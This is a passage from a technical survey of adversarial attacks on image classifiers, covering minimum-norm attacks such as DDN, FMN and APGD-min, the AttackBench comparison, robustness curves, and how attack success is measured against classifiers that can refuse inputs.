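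1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, divide it by its l2 length, and add a step of size α in that direction to δ.
2. If the image before this step was adversarial, multiply the radius ε by 1 − γ. Otherwise, multiply it by 1 + γ.
3. Rescale δ to a length of exactly ε.
4. Clip the image to the valid pixel range.

DDN returns the shortest successful perturbation it found. Its third step always places the perturbation on the surface of the ball, whereas PGD's projection shortens a perturbation only if it is too long.

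Suppose DDN starts from the point that PGD found at radius 0.5, with γ = 0.05. The direction is already right, so only the length changes. The radius falls to 0.475, 0.451, 0.429 and 0.407, and the attack succeeds at each. It fails at 0.387, so DDN increases the radius to 0.406, where the attack succeeds again. One decrease and one increase together multiply the radius by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so the successful values slowly approach the boundary. Seven such pairs take the radius from 0.407 to 0.4002.

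Rony and colleagues chose 5% because of how computers store images. The smallest possible change to an image file is one brightness step in one value, which has an l2 length of 1/255. They wanted a γ with which the radius could fall from 1 to below 1.5/255 within 100 iterations, which requires a γ of about 0.05. They reduced α gradually from 1 to 0.01.

In a comparison on 1,000 ImageNet images, DDN with 100 iterations took less than ten minutes and gave a median perturbation of 0.323, while the Carlini-Wagner attack took more than 35 hours and gave 0.398. On MNIST, the Carlini-Wagner attack found slightly smaller perturbations, at 1.412 against 1.434 for DDN with 1,000 iterations. DeepFool had the lowest ImageNet median, 0.266, but it failed on 1.5% of the images, and its mean was higher than that of DDN with 1,000 iterations.

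DDN was also fast enough for adversarial training. Rony and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples from DDN, and it kept 67.6% accuracy at ε = 0.5 under the combined attacks of DDN, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. Mądry and colleagues' network, trained with PGD against l-infinity perturbations, kept 56.1%. Much of the gap may come from the choice of norm in training, so the comparison doesn't establish that minimum-norm attacks make better training examples.

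### FMN estimates the distance to the boundary

The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN) of Pintor and colleagues extends DDN's idea to other norms. For l2, the main change is how it sets the radius. Until it has found an adversarial example, FMN uses

ε = ‖δ‖₂ + m(x + δ) / ‖∇m(x + δ)‖₂.

The second term would be the distance to the boundary if the margin were linear. At the start of the two-pixel example, the estimate is 0 + 2/5 = 0.4. After a step of length 0.3, the margin is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.3 + 0.5/5, again 0.4. The second step reaches the boundary. On a real network, the estimate is approximate, so FMN recalculates it at every iteration.

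After FMN first succeeds, it shrinks ε with each success and enlarges it with each failure, as DDN does. After a success, it also caps ε at the length of the shortest successful perturbation so far. FMN reduces γ over the run, for example from 0.05 to 0.0001, so that ε oscillates less around the distance to the boundary. It uses the margin as its loss, which avoids saturation, and its projection doesn't lengthen perturbations shorter than ε. *HO-FMN* (2024), a later study of how to configure the attack, describes a version that starts with no limit on ε so that the attack can explore freely in its first steps.

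Pintor and colleagues compared FMN with DDN, the Carlini-Wagner attack and two boundary-following attacks on seven networks. When they tuned every attack separately for each image, FMN found or tied for the lowest median l2 perturbation on six networks. When they used one setting per dataset, it did so on four. FMN was better suited to other norms, and its advantage over DDN for l2 was small.

The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained against l-infinity attacks seemed to resist l2 perturbations of up to 4.5 only because the search for adversarial examples was weak. FMN's median perturbation on that network was 1.23, so half of the tested digits had an adversarial example within that distance. The median was 1.71 for DDN and 4.22 for the Carlini-Wagner attack.

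FMN, a minimum-norm attack, can outperform PGD even at a fixed perturbation budget. On two ImageNet classifiers at ε = 0.15, FMN succeeded on 65.8% and 66.2% of images, compared with 61.7% and 61.4% for PGD with the same number of queries.

### ALMA and PDGD adjust the penalty during the search

The Carlini-Wagner attack restarts the optimisation whenever it changes C, whereas Lagrangian methods change the weight of the constraint during the search. In the two-pixel example, the correct weight, or Lagrange multiplier, is the threshold of 0.16 found above.

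A standard augmented Lagrangian method starts with a multiplier λ and a penalty factor ρ, and minimises

‖δ‖₂² + max(0, λ + ρ·m(x + δ))² / (2ρ).

It then replaces λ with max(0, λ + ρ·m(x + δ)) and minimises again. A positive margin means the image is still classified correctly, so the update raises λ, which gives the constraint more weight in the next round. In the example, with ρ = 1 and λ starting at 0, the first three minimisations give perturbations of length 0.370, 0.398 and 0.3998, and λ rises to 0.148, 0.159 and 0.160.

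*Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) found the standard method too slow for attacking networks because each round requires a complete minimisation. Its version, ALMA, updates the perturbation and the multiplier together without waiting for each minimisation to converge. It also smooths the multiplier with a moving average and adapts the learning rate to the distance it is minimising. ALMA works with measures of visual similarity as well as norms.

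Primal-dual gradient descent (PDGD), by Matyasko and Chau, is a simpler way to update both at once. It minimises

λ₁‖δ‖₂ + λ₂ log(1 + e^m),

with the two weights adding up to 1. The second term is a smooth substitute for the misclassification constraint. While the label is correct, PDGD raises λ₂ to push the image towards the boundary. Once the label is wrong, it lowers λ₂, and the norm term pulls the image back. In the example, the two terms balance exactly at the boundary when λ₁ is 0.71 and λ₂ is 0.29. PDGD multiplies the weights by positive factors, which keeps them positive, and it remembers the smallest successful perturbation.

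A related attack, PDPGD, handles norms that aren't smooth. It first takes a gradient step on the misclassification term alone and then shrinks the perturbation directly. For l2, the shrinking step subtracts a fixed amount from the perturbation's length. If that amount is 0.05, a length of 0.5 becomes 0.45. The separate step is useful mainly for other norms, since the l2 norm is smooth everywhere except at zero.

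### APGD-min gives Auto-PGD a moving radius

A fixed-budget attack can also search for the smallest perturbation if the attacker runs it at several radii. Starting at ε = 1, for example, the attacker halves ε after a success and doubles it after a failure. Once one radius has succeeded and another has failed, a binary search narrows the interval between them. This works well but divides the iterations among many runs.

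*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) introduced APGD-min, which searches for the smallest perturbation in a single run. It keeps Auto-PGD's projected steps, momentum and checkpoints, and adds a radius that adapts as in FMN. The first radius comes from the linear estimate of the distance to the boundary. The radius then shrinks after each success, towards the length of the smallest successful perturbation so far, and grows after each failure. The step size changes in proportion to the radius. At a checkpoint, the attack can halve the step size and continue from the best adversarial example found so far.

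### AttackBench compares attacks on equal terms

Papers that introduce attacks often use different networks, settings and numbers of iterations, so their results are hard to compare. AttackBench, the benchmark of Cinà and colleagues, tests 102 implementations of 20 attacks under the same conditions. It allows each attack 2,000 queries per image, counting both forward and backward passes. A wrapper around the network counts the queries and saves the smallest adversarial perturbation found, even if the attack would return a larger one. Fixed-budget attacks search over ε within the same 2,000 queries.

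The benchmark ranks attacks by their robustness curves, which plot accuracy under attack against the perturbation budget ε. Suppose the smallest perturbations an attack finds for three images have lengths of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. Accuracy is 100% for budgets below 0.2, then 67% until 0.4, 33% until 0.8 and 0% from 0.8 onward. A stronger attack finds smaller perturbations, so its curve falls sooner and has less area beneath it.

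To obtain a reference, Cinà and colleagues take the smallest perturbation that any tested attack found for each image. They then score each attack by its optimality:

optimality = (ρ₀ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρ₀ε₀ − area under the reference curve).

Here ρ₀ is the accuracy without an attack, and ε₀ is the budget at which the reference curve reaches zero. Both areas are measured from 0 to ε₀. If the three lengths above are the reference, the area under the reference curve is their mean, 0.467, and the denominator is 0.8 − 0.467 = 0.333. An attack that finds lengths of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 has an area of 0.5 and scores (0.8 − 0.5)/0.333, or 90%. The overall score is the average across networks.

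The table gives l2 optimality, in per cent, for one of the better implementations of each attack on five CIFAR-10 networks. One has no defence, and another has a mathematical guarantee of some robustness. The "unseen attacks" network was trained to resist attacks it hadn't encountered. The fourth obscures its gradients, and the last combines adversarial training with additional data.

| Attack | No defence | Certified | Unseen attacks | Obscured gradients | Additional data | Average |
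|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | 98.0 | 88.7 | 98.0 | 83.2 | 96.6 | 92.9 |
| Auto-PGD | 97.9 | 81.1 | 96.6 | 92.8 | 96.0 | 92.9 |
| Auto-PGD, targeted | 98.9 | 78.6 | 92.0 | 93.9 | 97.5 | 92.2 |
| PDGD | 97.9 | 82.3 | 97.7 | 84.0 | 96.8 | 91.7 |
| FMN | 97.5 | 85.2 | 93.7 | 81.2 | 96.4 | 90.8 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 96.0 | 58.2 | 81.3 | 79.0 | 94.4 | 81.8 |
| ALMA | 98.9 | 82.8 | 62.5 | 37.6 | 98.4 | 76.0 |
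| DeepFool | 67.2 | 57.6 | 27.1 | 0.9 | 50.0 | 40.6 |

DDN and Auto-PGD share first place, and DDN also led on ImageNet, ahead of targeted Auto-PGD. But the top five attacks are only 2.1 points apart, and their order changes from network to network. ALMA has the highest score on two networks and a very low one on the network with obscured gradients, so its average poorly predicts its score on a particular target. The Carlini-Wagner scores reflect the limit on queries, which is far below the tens of thousands that the attack used in earlier comparisons.

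Cinà and colleagues noticed that nearly all the leading attacks normalise or project the gradient, and that none of the top-ranked ones uses a fixed step size. Code quality mattered just as much. On ImageNet under l2, Auto-PGD scored 95.9% in one library, which used the DLR loss by default, and 36.2% in its original implementation, which used cross-entropy. Anyone relying on a published ranking should therefore check which version of an attack it refers to.

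### The best combination is not the list of best attacks

No single attack reached 100% in AttackBench, which suggests combining several. Scionis and colleagues looked for the best way to divide a limited number of queries among minimum-norm attacks. They used 30 defended networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each network and norm. They built the combinations on 17 networks and tested them on the other 13.

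Their procedure starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds the allocation of queries that raises average optimality most per query. It can also add random restarts, or runs that each target a particular wrong class. The researchers recorded the combinations at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each combination extends the previous one, so an evaluator can start with the smallest and continue if necessary.

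The 4,000-query combination for l2 used 1,000 queries for ALMA, 1,400 for PDGD and 1,600 for APGD-min. In the 12,000-query combination, PDGD received just over half the queries. Neither combination included DDN or FMN, although both attacks were available and DDN had ranked first in AttackBench. DDN's exclusion is compatible with its ranking because an ensemble benefits from an attack that finds smaller perturbations on images where the others do poorly, and an attack that is good everywhere may add nothing. ALMA's failures on some networks also matter little when other attacks in the ensemble succeed there.

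On 12 of the 13 test networks, the 4,000-query combination matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality under l2. AutoAttack used up to about 7,000 queries per image on those networks for its customary perturbation budget alone. The comparison favoured the new method, because the reference perturbations came from the same pool of attacks as the combinations. AutoAttack doesn't produce a robustness curve, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten perturbation budgets and joined the results with straight lines.

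Measuring accuracy at a single budget avoids both problems. By this measure, the l2 combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 test networks. With 12,000 queries, they left accuracy 1.5 points lower than AutoAttack did on average. The largest difference was on an ImageNet network at ε = 3, where accuracy was 15.5%, compared with 20.3% under AutoAttack. On most CIFAR-10 networks, the difference was less than a point. AutoAttack did slightly better under l-infinity.

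"Optimal" in both studies means best within the pool of attacks. If every attack in the pool misses the nearest adversarial example, they can all score close to 100% and still overestimate robustness. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their pool contains only gradient-based attacks, so it can't fairly evaluate a defence that obscures gradients. AttackBench's pool has the same limitation.

### Robustness curves can cross

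A minimum-norm attack produces the whole robustness curve from one run per image, while PGD needs a new run for each budget ε. Accuracy under attack at any ε is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the minimum-norm attack needed a perturbation longer than ε.

The curve can change which defence looks more robust. At ε = 0.5, AutoAttack left one CIFAR-10 network in the 2026 study with 71.1% accuracy and another with 58.9%, but the second was more robust at larger budgets. The first had been trained against l-infinity attacks, and the second against l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks together. When Scionis and colleagues ranked the 20 CIFAR-10 networks at ten l2 budgets, 17 moved by at least five places.

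They propose a single score for the whole curve, the Defense Optimality Index. It is the area under a network's curve divided by the area under a reference curve, which uses, for each image, the largest perturbation that any of the networks required. Of the two networks whose curves cross, the one that was 12 points behind at ε = 0.5 scores slightly higher, at 60.4% compared with 59.5%.

This score removes the need to choose one ε, but not the need to judge which budgets matter. It gives accuracy at large budgets the same weight as accuracy at small ones, even though a large enough perturbation may change what the picture shows. Scionis and colleagues recommend also looking at the part of the curve that matters for the intended use.

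Curves also allow some evaluations to stop early. Additional queries can only reveal smaller perturbations, so they can't raise a network's curve. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an older defence's curve after 12,000, running the remaining 8,000 queries can't reverse the result. A stronger attack still could, if it lowered the older defence's curve by more than the new one's.

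## When has an attack beaten a classifier that can refuse?

A classifier with a reject option can respond to an altered image with the right label, a wrong label or a refusal, and researchers disagree about how to count the refusals. They also differ in which images they include and which rejection threshold they use, so the same attack can have very different success rates in two papers.

### The measures in use

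Tramèr counts an image as an error if the system mislabels or refuses the unaltered image, or if some perturbation within ε makes the system accept a wrong label. The robust error with detection is the share of such images. Refusing an altered image is not an error, but refusing an unaltered one has to be, because otherwise a detector that rejected every input would get a perfect score.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, use a confidence threshold τ and divide by a different total:

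robust error at τ = (images with an accepted wrong version within ε) / (images with any accepted version within ε).

They choose τ so that the classifier rejects at most 1% of the clean images it would label correctly. They exclude an image from the calculation if the classifier refuses both the image and every altered version of it. Their "false positive rate" is the share of adversarial examples that the classifier accepts, not the share of clean images it rejects.

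Both definitions refer to the worst perturbation within ε, so the result shouldn't depend on one weak run. Stutz and colleagues therefore keep the most confident error that any of their attacks found for each image. For their own defence on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the error was 23.6% under the best single run and 39.1% under all the runs combined.

Bryniarski and colleagues tested four detectors and reported the attack success rate at N (SR@N), the share of targeted attacks that succeed when the detector's false positive rate is N%. An SR@5 of 94% could mean that 94% of the images reached the target class and the detector caught none of them, or that all the images reached it and the detector caught 6%.

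*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) measures the two parts of such a success separately. The first is the share of correctly classified images whose labels the attack changes. The second is the share of those misclassified images that the detector accepts, which other papers call the bypass rate. The joint success rate is the product of the two.

### One attack on 1,000 images

Suppose a detector rejects 50 of 1,000 clean images, a false positive rate of 5%. Of the 950 it accepts, the classifier labels 900 correctly and 50 wrongly. The attacker chooses a wrong class for each of the 900 and gets the classifier to output that class for 400 of them. The detector accepts 380 of those 400.

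The attacker also tries the 50 images that the detector rejected when they were clean. The system now accepts 20 of them with a wrong label and 20 with the right one, and refuses every version of the other 10.

| Measure | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labels changed | 400 of 900 | 44% |
| Bypass rate | 380 of 400 | 95% |
| Joint success rate, or SR@5 | 380 of 900 | 42% |
| Robust error with detection | 480 of 1,000 | 48% |
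| Robust error after thresholding | 450 of 990 | 45% |

The attack fails on more than half the images, although its bypass rate makes it look as if it almost always succeeds. An attack that changed only 20 labels and got 19 of those images past the detector would have the same bypass rate. Reporting only the share of labels changed is also misleading, because that share can be 100% even if the detector catches every altered image.

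The two robust errors differ because they treat the 50 rejected clean images differently. Tramèr's measure counts all of them as errors, along with the 50 images that were already mislabelled and the 380 successes. Of those 50 rejected images, Stutz and colleagues' measure counts only the 20 that became accepted errors, and leaves out the 10 that the system always refuses.

### An average over thresholds can hide a useless detector

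Many papers summarise a detector's performance by the area under its receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of adversarial examples caught against the share of clean images wrongly rejected, as the threshold gets stricter. The AUC is the average height of the curve. It's also the probability that the detector rates a random adversarial example as more suspicious than a random clean image, so guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gives 100%.

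In the example, suppose each of the 380 accepted adversarial examples looks more suspicious than 800 of the clean images and less suspicious than the other 200, and the 20 that the detector caught look more suspicious than any clean image. The detector then catches 5% of the adversarial examples at any false positive rate below 20%, and all of them above it. Its AUC is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 100% = 81%, even though 95% of the adversarial examples pass at the threshold in use. To catch them, the operator would have to reject a fifth of all clean images.

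The choice of N has a similar effect on SR@N. The same attack has an SR@5 of 42%, but its SR@50 is zero because a detector that rejects half the clean images would catch all 400 adversarial examples. Bryniarski and colleagues report both values but call 50% an extreme upper bound, because it would halve the model's accuracy. One of the detectors they attacked did better than guessing only at false positive rates above 70%, which they describe as unusable.

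This happens in practice too. The detector trained in *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) had an AUC of 64.5% and a bypass rate of 95.6% under an l2 attack on CIFAR-10. Stutz and colleagues do not report the AUC, because they consider it unacceptable to reject a significant share of correctly classified clean images. That seems right for a classifier with a fixed threshold, but the AUC is more useful for comparing scores before anyone has chosen a threshold.

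An attack can beat a classifier that can refuse without being designed to avoid rejection. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) tested AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 classifiers that refuse uncertain inputs, and found that uncertainty no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. The classifiers gave wrong answers instead of refusing at thresholds a user might realistically choose.

### When refusals count as correct answers

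Sotgiu and colleagues count a refusal as an error when ε is zero and as correct when ε is above zero. In the example, this rule gives 90% accuracy on clean images. If the attacker makes changes too small to affect any output, accuracy rises to 95%, because the 50 refusals now count as correct. At the full budget, accuracy is 55%, compared with 52% under Tramèr's rule.

The gap can't be larger than the share of clean images that the system refuses, which is 10% in the experiments of Sotgiu and colleagues. They also plot the rejection rate beside the accuracy, and subtracting the rejection rate from the accuracy gives the share of attacked images that the system accepted and labelled correctly. On CIFAR-10, at l2 budgets between 0.1 and 1, a simpler defence refused more attacked images than theirs but had lower accuracy, because it made more mistakes on the images it accepted.

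### Is refusing a barely changed image a failure?

Under all these rules, a system can refuse an invisibly altered image without penalty, even if the classifier would have labelled it correctly. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* argues against designing detectors that reject such images, and the same objection applies to these scoring rules.

One solution is to penalize refusals. *ATRO* (2020) studies two-class problems in which the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and a fixed amount c for a refusal. If c is zero, refusing everything is the best strategy. If c is one half or more, refusing is never better than guessing at random, which is wrong half the time.

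Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, let the cost depend on the size of the perturbation. They argue that a classifier should be able to handle small changes, whereas refusal may be the best available response to a large one. If r is the distance between the original image and the refused one, their two main cost functions are:

- **Step:** the cost is 1 if r ≤ α₀ε, and 0 otherwise.
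- **Ramp:** the cost is (1 − r/ε)ᵗ, where a larger t makes the cost fall faster.

For each image, the attacker looks for the outcome within ε that has the highest loss. An accepted error has a loss of 1, and a refusal has a loss that depends on r. The total robust loss is the average over all images.

The total can be computed for many cost functions from a single curve. Let s(α) be the share of images for which the attacker can cause a refusal within αε or an accepted error within ε. At α = 0, only refusals of clean images count, so s(0) is the robust error with detection. At α = 1, every refusal within the budget counts as an error. The total robust loss is s(α₀) for the step cost, and for the ramp it is

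t ∫₀¹ s(α)(1 − α)ᵗ⁻¹ dα.

With t = 1, this is the area under the curve. Chen and colleagues call the plot of 1 − s(α) a robustness curve, but it holds ε fixed, unlike the robustness curves of minimum-norm attacks.

### Refusing near the boundary

Chen and colleagues use this measure to show when a reject option can help. They make an ordinary classifier refuse every input within δε of its decision boundary. In the earlier two-pixel example, the boundary is 0.4 from the original image. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.25, the system refuses anything within 0.125 of the boundary. If the attacker moves straight towards the boundary, the label stays correct up to a distance of 0.275, and the system refuses from there to 0.525. The attacker can move at most 0.5, so no accepted error is possible.

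Without the reject option, the label flips at 0.4 and the loss is 1. With it, the worst outcome is a refusal at 0.275, where the loss is 0.45 on a ramp with t = 1, about 0.20 with t = 2, and 0 on a step with α₀ = 0.5. But if the budget were only 0.3, the ordinary classifier would never make a mistake, and the reject option would only add refusals.

Chen and colleagues prove that, with two classes, s(α) for the new system is at most the ordinary classifier's robust error at a budget of max((α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε). When α is below 1 − δ, this budget is smaller than ε, so the guarantee is at least as good as the ordinary classifier's result. For larger α, the new system may do worse. No construction can improve the bound for every problem, because for each α there are simple cases in which every classifier does at least that badly.

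The distance from an image to a real network's decision boundary is hard to compute, so the defence, consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR), estimates it with an attack. CPR runs PGD from the incoming image within a small radius and refuses the image if the label changes. On CIFAR-10, the radius is 0.0055 in the l-infinity norm, about 1.4 brightness levels, and PGD takes 10 steps. Each prediction requires 10 additional forward and backward passes, plus a final check of the label.

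### Attacking for either outcome

To estimate s(α), Chen and colleagues need two attacks on each image. The outer attack searches the whole budget for an image that the classifier accepts but mislabels. For CPR, it tries each wrong class in turn and raises that class's probability both at the altered image and at the point where the defence's own PGD check ends. The inner attack searches within αε for an image that the classifier refuses. One version lowers the network's highest probability, since PGD can easily change an uncertain label. Another searches for an image whose label changes between the start and end of the check.

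They also attacked confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), a defence by Stutz and colleagues. CCAT trains a network to become less confident as an adversarial example moves away from the original, until it rates all classes equally likely at the edge of the training budget. On MNIST, where that budget is 0.3 in the l-infinity norm, the target probability for the true class has already fallen to about 55% at a distance of 0.02.

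At a test budget of 0.4, CCAT had a robust accuracy with detection of 75.5% on MNIST and refused only 1.8% of clean images. Yet Chen and colleagues could make it refuse 99.3% of the images with changes of at most 0.02. CCAT is trained to do roughly this, and these refusals count as successes under the usual measure.

The table gives the total robust loss in per cent, with l-infinity budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Under "free", refusals add to the loss only when the image is clean. Under "step", refusals within 5% of the budget also count in full, and "ramp" uses t = 1. The first and last rows use the same adversarially trained networks.

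| Defence | MNIST, free | MNIST, step | MNIST, ramp | CIFAR-10, free | CIFAR-10, step | CIFAR-10, ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | 8.4 | 8.5 | 11.7 | 50.0 | 50.1 | 51.5 |
| CCAT | 16.8 | 92.6 | 97.2 | 72.3 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
| CPR | 3.9 | 3.9 | 29.5 | 43.3 | 43.3 | 46.4 |

CPR has the lowest loss in every column except the MNIST ramp. There it does much worse than a plain confidence threshold because it refuses many larger perturbations. If any refusal within the budget counts as an error, CPR's accuracy on MNIST falls from 96.1% to at most 12.3%. The ranking therefore depends on the cost function, and Chen and colleagues recommend reporting the whole curve.

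The figures also depend on the strength of the attacks. On CIFAR-10, CCAT's robust accuracy with detection was 43.7% under the attack Stutz and colleagues designed, but 27.7% under the outer attack of Chen and colleagues. A later attack could also lower the CPR results. The definitions Chen and colleagues give work for any norm, but their experiments used only l-infinity, so the size of these effects under l2 is unknown.

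### Lowering confidence without changing the label

An attacker's goal may be to make the classifier refuse. If a perturbation moves the logits of the cat picture from 5, 3 and 1 to 4, 3.5 and 1, the label is still "cat", but the confidence falls to about 60%. With a threshold of 0.7, the classifier refuses a picture that it would have labelled correctly.

*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) calls this an under-confidence attack, and credits Galil and El-Yaniv with the first attacks on uncertainty. Their method, in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021), makes correct answers look less certain and wrong ones more certain without changing any labels. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 images right and refuses the 100 about which it is least confident. If it is less confident in every error than in any correct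 answer, it refuses exactly the 100 errors. If an attacker reverses that order, the classifier refuses 100 correct answers and accepts all the errors, so 11% of its accepted answers are wrong. Someone monitoring only label accuracy would not notice the attack. Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked SelectiveNet, a network that learns when to refuse during training.

In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) lowered a network's average confidence on CIFAR-100 from 91.6% to 46.5% while its accuracy stayed at 88.1%. Their l-infinity attack used only the network's output scores and needed a median of about 43 queries per image. Their l2 attacks had a similar but smaller effect.

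Lowering confidence was also easier than raising it. For images with a confidence of about 90%, it took a median of 6 queries to lower confidence by ten points and 31 to raise it by the same amount. The altered images were also harder to detect. One detector's AUC fell from 90.1% against an ordinary attack to 54.2% against the under-confidence version.

Robust error with detection does not count this kind of attack. If an attacker made the system in the 1,000-image example refuse all 900 images it had labelled correctly, the measured error would stay at 10%.

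### A safe outcome or a loss of service

Whether that is a serious flaw depends on what happens after a refusal. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) proposes an l2 detector for uses such as driving, content moderation and access control, and assumes that the service already has a meaningful fallback for refused inputs. A content filter, for example, might send a refused picture to a human moderator. If the moderators can keep up, a refusal causes only a short delay, while an accepted error could put a harmful picture online. Treating refusals as harmless is then a reasonable approximation.

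Chen and colleagues give the example of a car that refuses to read a slightly altered speed limit sign. The car may not know how to react and may need a person to take over, so an attacker who can cause such refusals can do damage without causing a wrong label. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) found that someone can also manipulate a model's confidence so that it denies service to particular groups while still performing well overall. The thesis proposes auditing the reported confidence to check that refusals reflect real uncertainty.

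The stratified measure accounts for the cost of lost service, but it assumes that this cost falls as the perturbation grows, which doesn't always hold. A driver who suddenly has to take over faces the same risk whether the attacker changed the sign slightly or a great deal. A fixed cost, as in *ATRO*, describes that situation better. The decreasing cost is better for judging the classifier itself, since it penalizes refusals most where correct answers are easiest to give. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the cost might also depend on the input, as it would if refusing a stop sign were more dangerous than refusing a parking sign.

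## How does the attack change when refusal depends on the classifier's own scores?

A minimum-norm attack stops just past the decision boundary, where the two most probable classes are nearly tied. Neither can have a probability much above one half, so a classifier that accepts only high-confidence predictions refuses the result.

The two-pixel example shows how much farther the attacker has to go. Treat it as a two-class network with the margin m = 3x₁ + 4x₂ + 2. Its confidence in the wrong class is 1/(1 + eᵐ), which reaches a threshold t when m = −ln(t/(1 − t)). The margin starts at 2 and falls by 5 per unit of distance in the best direction, so the classifier accepts the wrong label from a distance of

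(2 + ln(t/(1 − t))) / 5.

The label flips at 0.40. A threshold of 0.7 requires a margin of −0.847 and a distance of 0.57, and a threshold of 0.9 requires a margin of −2.197 and a distance of 0.84. PGD with ε = 0.5 gets the margin down to −0.5, which gives the wrong class a confidence of 62%, so both thresholds refuse its best image. But the stricter threshold would also refuse the original image, whose confidence is 88%. (The figure of 0.84 ignores the pixel range as well. With both pixels black, the wrong class reaches only 82%.)

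The extra distance depends on how steeply confidence rises beyond the boundary. If the logits in the example were ten times as large, the label would still flip at 0.40, but a threshold of 0.9 would add only 0.04 to the distance instead of 0.44. A threshold therefore adds little distance when a network is confident almost everywhere. When Stutz and colleagues let ordinarily trained networks refuse uncertain inputs, the robust error was still 100% on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 under l2 budgets of 2 or 3.

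The Carlini-Wagner attack can go past the decision boundary if the attacker raises κ, the required lead in logits, but κ alone doesn't determine the confidence. With K classes, a lead of κ guarantees only a confidence of at least 1/(1 + (K − 1)e^(−κ)), which is the value when all the other classes tie for second place. To guarantee a confidence of 0.9, the attacker needs κ = 2.2 with two classes and κ = 4.4 with ten. If most of the ten classes have much lower logits than the top one, κ = 4.4 makes the perturbation larger than necessary.

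A fixed-budget attack avoids this conversion because it can use the whole budget to increase confidence. *Wild Patterns* (2017) recommends such maximum-confidence attacks for testing security and reserves minimal perturbations for studying how sensitive a model is.

### Raising a wrong class instead of lowering the right one

Suppose the threshold t is above one half. A wrong class that reaches it must be the top class, since the probabilities add up to 1. The attacker can therefore succeed within the budget exactly when the solution of

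maximise p_k(x + δ) over all wrong classes k and all δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε

is at least t. The threshold doesn't appear in the problem, so one solution answers the question for every t above one half. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, accordingly says that an attacker working on a single image needn't know the defender's threshold. With a batch of images and limited computing time, knowing it helps, because the attacker can leave each image alone once it passes and work on the others.

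The argument fails when the threshold is below one half. With a threshold of 0.35, a classifier gives the right label to an image with probabilities of 45% for the true class, 40% for one wrong class and 15% for another. It accepts but mislabels an image with 31%, 38% and 31%, even though that image's highest wrong-class probability is lower.

Ordinary attack losses aim at something else. Raising cross-entropy is the same as lowering the true class's probability, and with more than two classes that probability can go to several wrong classes at once. Take the cat picture again, and suppose the attacker can reach either of two points within the budget:

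| Logits (cat, dog, truck) | Probability of cat | Highest wrong class | Margin | Result at threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4 | 2.4% | 49% | −3 | refused |
| 2.5, 5, 1 | 7.5% | 91% | −2.5 | accepted as "dog" |

Both cross-entropy and the margin loss rank the first point above the second, so the attack fails. Only the confidence in a wrong class ranks the two points correctly. In a two-class problem, all three rank points the same way, because any probability taken from the true class goes to the other class.

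PGD needs only the new loss. In practice it is better to maximise log p_k, whose gradient is ∇z_k − Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ. If the network is almost certain of the true class y, this gradient is close to ∇z_k − ∇z_y and doesn't vanish, unlike the gradient of untargeted cross-entropy.

### One run for each wrong class

The maximisation runs over classes as well as perturbations, and a single search can settle early on a wrong class that isn't the best target. In the DeepFool example, the cat picture has logits of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for truck. Its boundary with dog is 0.4 away and its boundary with truck is 0.2 away. Dog's logit gains on cat's at a rate of 5 per unit of distance, and truck's at a rate of 20. Suppose the logits are linear and the two directions are at right angles. A search that follows the leading wrong class moves towards dog, because dog starts with a higher logit than truck. With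 ε = 0.5, dog's logit can get at most 0.5 ahead of cat's, which gives a confidence of at most 62%. A search aimed at truck ends with truck's logit 6 ahead of cat's and a confidence of 99.7%.

Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot proposed the MaxConfidence procedure in 2018. It makes a targeted run for each wrong class and keeps the image that the classifier misclassifies with the highest confidence. This takes nine runs per image on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet. According to the *attacks module* documentation for CleverHans, a library of attack code, the procedure gives the best possible attack at every threshold above 0.5 if the underlying optimiser is optimal, which PGD is not on a deep network.

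Goodfellow's "attack bundling" extends the same rule from target classes to whole attacks, keeping the most confident error found for each image. Reporting only the best single attack can greatly understate the error rate. If each of 100 attacks succeeds on a different one of 100 images, the classifier's error rate is 1% under the best attack and 100% under the bundle. In a test on an MNIST network with an l-infinity budget of 0.3, a bundle of 40-step PGD, 1,000-step PGD and random noise was only slightly stronger than the 1,000-step PGD alone. Adding restarts helped more.

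### Deep Neural Rejection scores several layers

Deep Neural Rejection (DNR), the 2019 defence by Sotgiu and colleagues, refuses an image when its highest final class score is below a threshold θ. DNR attaches support vector machines to the network's layers (the last three on MNIST). Each machine scores every class with a weighted sum of terms e^(−γ‖z − zᵢ‖²), where z is the image's activation, each zᵢ is a stored training example, and γ controls how quickly the terms shrink with distance. Another support vector machine combines all these scores into the final score for each class.

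Since the threshold acts as an extra class, an unmodified attack might treat "reject" as one more wrong class and settle for a refusal. Sotgiu and colleagues leave that class out of their objective, which is to minimise

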